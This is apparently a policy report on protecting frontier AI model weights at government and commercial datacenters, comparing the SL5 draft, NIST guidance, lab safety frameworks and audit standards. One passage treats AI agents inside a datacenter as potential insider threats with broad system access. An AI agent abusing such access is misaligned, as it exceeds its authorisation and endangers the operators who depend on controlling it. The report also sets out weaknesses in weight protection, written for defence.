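The table repeats the calculation for other machines, and for a run ten times as large, which is closer to what a new frontier model might need. It assumes 300 trillion useful operations per second for each El Capitan chip and 900 trillion for each Blackwell GPU. Because Amazon hasn't said how much of its expansion is classified, the third row assumes that a tenth of it is, and that this tenth is all in one place and uses only Blackwell GPUs.

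| Machine | Accelerators | Power | The Llama 3 run | Ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado (classified) | 2,560 | 3 MW | 14 months | 12 years |
| El Capitan (classified) | 44,000 | 30 MW | 1 month | 11 months |
| A tenth of Amazon's expansion | 65,000 | 130 MW | 8 days | 2.5 months |
| Solstice (planned, unclassified) | 100,000 | 200 MW | 5 days | 7 weeks |

Venado can run a frontier model but can't realistically train one. El Capitan could have trained a leading model of 2024 in about a month, but training a much larger one would mean stopping its weapons simulations for most of a year. Commercial campuses that draw hundreds of megawatts don't have to make that tradeoff. Amazon's expansion could give agencies as much computing power as those campuses have, if enough of it is classified and in one place, and if agencies don't divide it among thousands of small jobs.

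Computing power is only one obstacle to developing a frontier model on a classified network. A lab runs many experiments before its final training run, and its researchers change their code constantly. Those researchers would all need clearances, which would exclude most of the foreign ones. It would be more realistic to develop the model elsewhere and use the classified site to adapt it to secret data, which takes far less computing power.

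An official quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* says the weapons labs will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on classified data. The leader of a joint project by Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia says commercial models often answer the labs' specialized questions poorly. As a first step, the three labs trained a prototype language model together. Each lab trained the model on its own data, which never left that lab, and then sent its updated weights to the other two. The software averaged the three versions before the next round.

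This suggests that secure sites can train a model together without a constant connection, although a prototype is weak evidence that this would work for a frontier model. Training this way would break the SL5 draft's rule against connecting enclaves at different sites, unless couriers carried the weights. The labs needed a formal agreement before they could share weights, because anyone who has a model's weights may be able to extract some of its training data.

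For the same reason, a commercial model that the labs retrained on nuclear secrets would probably become classified. Its developer couldn't take the retrained version back to its own facilities, and the government would have a clear legal duty to guard it.

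## What commercial AI campuses achieve today

The commercial campuses where AI labs train their models are much bigger than government machines such as Venado. Colossus 2, the campus xAI started in Memphis, uses about 400 times as much power for computing as Venado.

### Three of the largest campuses

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks 99 AI datacenters whose computers can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. The three in the table account for about a fifth of that. (xAI is now called SpaceXAI and belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.)

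| | Colossus 2, Tennessee | New Carlisle, Indiana | Abilene, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1,246 MW | 1,037 MW | 824 MW |
| Owner of the chips | SpaceXAI | Amazon | Oracle |
| Operator of the buildings | SpaceXAI | Amazon | Crusoe |
| Users | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Chips | NVIDIA B200 and B300 | Amazon Trainium2 | NVIDIA B200 and B300 |

These sizes are estimates. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, and Epoch assumes that the last two opened around November 1.

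New Carlisle is part of Project Rainier, the cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that Rainier spans three states and that Claude ran on a million of its chips. A campus in Mississippi is probably part of Rainier too, but Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* lists Anthropic only as a speculative user.

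Outsiders can learn a lot about these campuses. Epoch uses satellite and drone images, permits and company filings, and estimates a site's power partly from its outdoor cooling equipment. Its sources for Abilene include an air-permit application with blueprints for the first two buildings. Under ICD 705, a security plan would control who may see such drawings. An SL5 campus would still need permits for its gas turbines, but its owner could probably leave the Red Zones' layout out of the application.

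The companies publish much less about security. Amazon says it protects its datacenters with fences, guards, cameras and several entry checks, and that it destroys old drives. These are sensible measures against burglars and careless staff. Amazon's description covers its datacenters as a group, so it doesn't show whether New Carlisle has additional protections.

### Six companies at one site

The SL5 draft mostly assumes that a lab controls its own building. The Abilene campus involves at least six companies, not counting NVIDIA, the guards and the subcontractors. OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, in buildings that Crusoe developed and runs. Lancium owns the campus, and investors including Blue Owl put up much of the money. Mortenson, a construction firm, worked on the substations.

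When a GPU fails, the technician who replaces it may work for Oracle or a firm Oracle hires, and the guard who lets the technician in may work for a Crusoe contractor. OpenAI might employ neither. To apply the five Sensitivity Levels there, OpenAI would have to write them into its contract with Oracle, and Oracle would have to pass them on to Crusoe. Privacy law may also stop employers from freely sharing background checks, so OpenAI might learn only that someone had passed.

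Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" at shared datacenters. Users want their data to stay private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the site from malicious code that a tenant might run. Their NIST draft treats security as a responsibility that all three share, but *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm's review, finds that the draft's measures put more emphasis on the operator. That emphasis is reasonable for doors and guards, but the model's owner bears the loss if someone steals the weights, so it needs the right to inspect the site and to cut the outbound connection without asking anyone.

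The arrangement at Colossus 2 is stranger because the landlord is a competitor. SpaceXAI develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists both companies as users, along with Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at Colossus and Colossus 2, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted in Willison (2026). If Anthropic keeps weights there, a competitor's staff look after the machines that hold them. For a covered model, Anthropic would want its own enclave and custodians, and SpaceXAI would have to accept that locked room in its datacenter.

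Either party can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so neither has much reason to invest in the building. If a shielded hall takes two years to build, Anthropic could pay for one and lose it before it opened. SpaceXAI can count on only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion. That would cover a shield, but the next tenant might not want one. A lab that plans to rent an SL5 site therefore needs a lease much longer than the construction period.

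### Which thieves the labs promise to stop

Labs' safety frameworks are their main public promises about protecting weights. Those from 2025 mostly stop well short of SL5.

| Framework | Attackers or measures it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Uses RAND's levels, up to SL4 | Top-priority state operations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Mostly lists security measures, including outside audits | Names no class of attacker as out of scope |
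| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees and untargeted state hacking | State operations aimed at Anthropic, and the most capable insiders |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated thief who doesn't work for a state | States |

DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, while the SL5 Task Force thinks the same model needs SL5. Such a model would be a top-priority target for a state.

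The entry for Anthropic comes from the "ASL-3" security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The standard does not cover state programs that target the company with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider, or around ten other groups with resources like a state's. Until May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On May 14, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised. The standard therefore covers less than RAND's SL3, which is supposed to stop insiders.

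Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard. Narrowing a promise just before it takes effect looks bad, but it may have been the more honest choice, since a company shouldn't claim to stop trained spies on its staff if it can't.

Anthropic has since replaced this policy with version 3.0, announced in February (Anthropic, 2026), which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. The 2025 list of attackers is good evidence of what the company then thought it could defend against, but it isn't a reliable guide to what it promises now.

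Vaguely worded security promises are hard to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers partly on whether they set a measurable security target for each level of danger. Magic, a coding-model company, says in a policy quoted there that its security controls will make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors". The policy scored zero on this criterion because it contains no numbers. A measurable version could specify the attacker's budget, as the SL5 draft does, or how many days the defenses must keep out a team hired to break in.

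### Promises, self-assessments and estimates

In a framework, a lab promises what it will do, and outsiders mostly depend on the lab to learn whether it has kept that promise. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is more useful because it describes measures already in place, which the company said it had adopted before it was sure that its models needed them. But the report is Anthropic's own account of how it implemented a standard it wrote.

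The only industry-wide estimate is informal. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few of the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while some labs were much further behind. If she was right, even the best labs had reached the level meant for criminals and were only beginning to prepare for attacks by states. She said that the estimate was her own and that nobody states these levels publicly. She deals with the labs' security teams, so her estimate is more credible than an ordinary outsider's, but it is now about a year and a half old and she gave no method that others could check.

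In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. They note that most efforts to manage AI risk are still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They consider it unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems. That judgment covers all kinds of safeguards, from refusing dangerous requests to protecting model weights, so it doesn't show what security level any lab has reached.

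### What a certificate covers

Outside auditors check cloud companies mostly for ordinary business security. These companies usually have a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Amazon and Oracle have both for their cloud services, but a customer has to check whether they cover a particular campus.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls meet a set of general criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months. The auditor might pick 25 people who left the company and check that each lost access on time. ISO 27001 certifies that a company has a working system for finding and managing security risks. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and justifies its choice of controls.

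These audits catch failures such as a forgotten account that a thief could use. But a lab can pass both without anyone trying to steal its weights as a test, and neither standard requires a shielded room or accelerators that resist a hostile host.

The Foundation for American Innovation compared such standards with the needs of a datacenter that trains frontier models. It concluded in February 2026 that the standards work well for their intended systems but were not designed for AI training. It found five gaps besides the missing protection against stray signals.

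**Internal traffic.** Ordinary security tools inspect data at the edge of the network. In a training cluster, most data moves between accelerators, where there is often nowhere to inspect it. The 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack can exchange about 130 terabytes per second. A very fast firewall might inspect 100 gigabytes per second, so one rack would need about 1,300 of them.

**Management systems.** An attacker who takes over the system that runs the servers' management controllers can spread to the whole cluster. The Foundation wants operators to guard the management network as strictly as anything else they own.

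**Hardware and firmware.** Each accelerator, network card and switch runs its own firmware, which the operator has to trust. Buyers have little leverage over the few companies that make these parts.

**Checkpoints.** During training, a lab regularly saves a copy of the model's weights, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume after a failure. A lab that saves one every half hour during a 54-day run makes about 2,600 copies. It will delete most of them, but a thief needs only one. Existing standards don't adequately cover how to protect checkpoints.

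**Response to attacks.** A company that suspects a break-in would normally disconnect the affected machines, but in a training cluster that can stop the whole run. Anthropic pays about $40 million a day to rent its capacity at the two Colossus sites, so a security team will be under great pressure to keep the machines running while it investigates. The lab should decide in advance who may stop a run and on what evidence.

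The Foundation studied the simple case of a datacenter with one owner and one tenant. Abilene and Colossus 2 are more complicated, so their gaps are probably wider.

Its near-term advice is for operators to begin with the strictest set of controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, protect checkpoint storage, isolate the management network and write response plans for events such as stolen weights or a poisoned training run. A lab could do nearly all of this in its existing buildings. The work would still be useful if the lab later chose SL5, because the SL5 draft consists of additions to the same catalog.

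### NIST's draft for AI datacenters

Guo and Tomlinson start from the supercomputers that NIST already has security guidance for and ask how an AI datacenter differs. They describe 14 groups of threats. Several, such as altered hardware, insiders and attacks on management controllers, also appear in the SL5 draft. Others matter more at a commercial site:

- An attacker who rents part of a machine may break out of a virtual machine and reach another customer's data.
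- An accelerator may still have one tenant's data in its memory when the next tenant starts using it.
- Someone can flood a model with requests that take a lot of computing, or copy its abilities through distillation.
- Datacenters that train a model together need long connections, which attackers can tap.

The draft also covers chips that return wrong answers without any error message. Some chips do this by accident, because factory tests miss some defects. Sabotage of this kind would be hard to recognize, since an engineer who finds a chip that occasionally miscalculates will probably suspect a manufacturing defect first.

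Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as potential insiders because the agents act on their own inside the datacenter, a useful addition to ordinary advice about employees. An agent can't carry a storage drive out of the building, but it may have access to more systems than any one engineer and can work all night.

Operators should strengthen the gateway that receives outside requests, and log the requests and the answers. They should monitor the site closely, check every user and device continuously, and use hardware security such as confidential computing. A person should give final approval to critical actions, such as releasing a new model. Operators should make sure training can continue after a machine fails. They should plan for security, and for ways to verify it, from the start.

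The table compares this advice with the standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

| Area | NIST draft | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Includes states, but sets no level of attack to withstand | A state operation with up to $1 billion |
| Building | Left to a related NIST effort | Shielded Red Zones |
| Network | A guarded gateway to the outside | No connection to outside networks |
| Outbound data | Rate limits are an option for some high-security sites | A hardware limit on every weight enclave |
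| Staff | A person approves critical actions; vetting left to the related effort | Five vetting levels, and two people for any operation on weights |
| Chips | Recommends confidential computing | Accelerators that don't depend on the CPU for protection |
| Supply chain | Describes threats but leaves the security measures to the related effort | Inspections, supplier checks and custom parts |

The two documents have different purposes. NIST's draft is meant to improve the security of datacenters used to sell AI services to the public, where a gateway is unavoidable. It doesn't require a limit on outbound data, so a thief could still take a terabyte in an afternoon from a lab that followed all of its advice.

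Private companies do not have to follow the draft. Federal agencies may use it, but NIST guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems agree. NIST published the draft on July 27, 2026, as an initial public draft and took comments until September 25. Guo and Tomlinson say that AI datacenter security still lacks its own established standards and best practices, and present the draft as groundwork for future guidelines.

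### Campuses within range of an enemy

In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and further damage from water used in fire suppression. It advised customers to move their work to other regions.

Cloud providers spread each region over several datacenters so that the failure of one doesn't stop the service. This protects against a fire or a broken transformer, which rarely affects two sites at once, but an enemy can choose to hit several on the same day. Long-range attack drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while Epoch estimates that the New Carlisle campus has cost $39.3 billion so far.

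The attack also shows the limits of a host state's protection, since some drones got through the Emirates' modern air defenses. A private owner could have done even less, so a datacenter in such a place needs military protection, even though it may not be enough. Because drones don't steal weights, a lab that worries only about theft could accept the risk and keep a copy of its work elsewhere.

In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about four times that of Colossus 2 today. The Emirati company G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt.

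Supporters say the Gulf has plenty of energy and money, and would buy Chinese technology if America refused to sell. They also argue that smuggling is a small risk, because racks of accelerators weigh more than a ton each and inspectors can count them. Critics point out that the host state controls the land, the power supply and the police, and that G42 used to work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. G42 says it has cut those ties.

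Counting racks works well against chip smuggling, but it does nothing to protect model weights, because a frontier model fits on a few drives that a person can carry in one hand. Under ICD 705's rules for building abroad, a Red Zone in a high-threat country would also need American workers with security clearances to close up the walls, and a campus of several gigawatts would need a large number of them.

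A lab could still use the Abu Dhabi campus for models that it would sell to the public anyway, as long as it keeps covered models at home. That reduces the security problem while keeping access to the campus's energy. Training a covered model there would be much harder to justify, since the host government could enter the building and a hostile government could destroy it.

### From the walls to the suppliers

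**Building.** Satellite images and permits show where the halls are and how their owners cool them. At New Carlisle, the cooling would make radio shielding very difficult. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes direct air-based cooling. Each of the 18 buildings uses about 58 megawatts. If the air warms by 12 degrees Celsius inside, fans have to move about 4,000 cubic meters per second through each building. At 4 meters per second, that takes about 1,000 square meters of openings for incoming air and the same area for outgoing air. A shield would have to cover all of these openings with metal honeycomb, whose narrow cells let air through but block radio waves. Amazon has 14 buildings left to finish there, which Epoch expects in 2028, so it could plan for shielding in those.

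The first 239 megawatts of Colossus 2 were running less than eight months after workers began clearing land, about the time it takes to get a single Top Secret clearance. Amazon claims to have guards and layered access controls at its datacenters. For all three campuses, it is unknown how well the walls block signals, how quickly armed guards would arrive and who vetted the builders.

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models over the internet, so the machines that serve those customers can't be on an isolated network. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, it said it had put preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth around its weights. This is the closest any lab has publicly come to the bandwidth cap in the SL5 draft. Anthropic hasn't published the rate, and it's unclear whether the limit is enforced in hardware, which matters because software isolation failed at several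 labs in 2026.

**Staff.** The number of employers at Abilene is on record. Anthropic says that access to its weights requires approval from two people. This is the right rule, but it applies only to people who log in, and a technician can work on the hardware without logging in. The biggest unknown in this area is how Oracle, Crusoe and SpaceXAI vet the people who open the racks. A lab could find out by asking for the procedures before it signs a lease.

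**Chips.** SpaceX's stock-market filing describes two clusters at Colossus 2, one with 110,000 GB200 processors and the other with 110,000 GB300s. Oracle's first racks at Abilene also contained GB200s. Both types use the Grace CPU, so anyone who controls the host at either campus can probably read the weights, as on Venado.

Amazon says that Nitro, which it uses at New Carlisle, keeps its staff out of customers' data. In 2023 NCC Group, a security company, reviewed Nitro's design at Amazon's request and found no gap that would undermine this claim. That is better evidence than most of the industry offers, but a design review can't show whether a factory altered a chip, or how well the hardware would resist a state that stole a server and attacked it in a laboratory.

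**Supply chain.** The makers of the main chips are publicly known, but the makers of the pumps, cables and voltage regulators mostly aren't. It isn't known whether anyone inspected the servers for tampering, but there would have been time. Epoch thinks about 50,000 GPUs arrived and started running in Abilene's first building within three months. With four GPUs on each removable tray, that is 12,500 trays. At two hours per tray, about 50 inspectors could have opened and checked every one without delaying the building.
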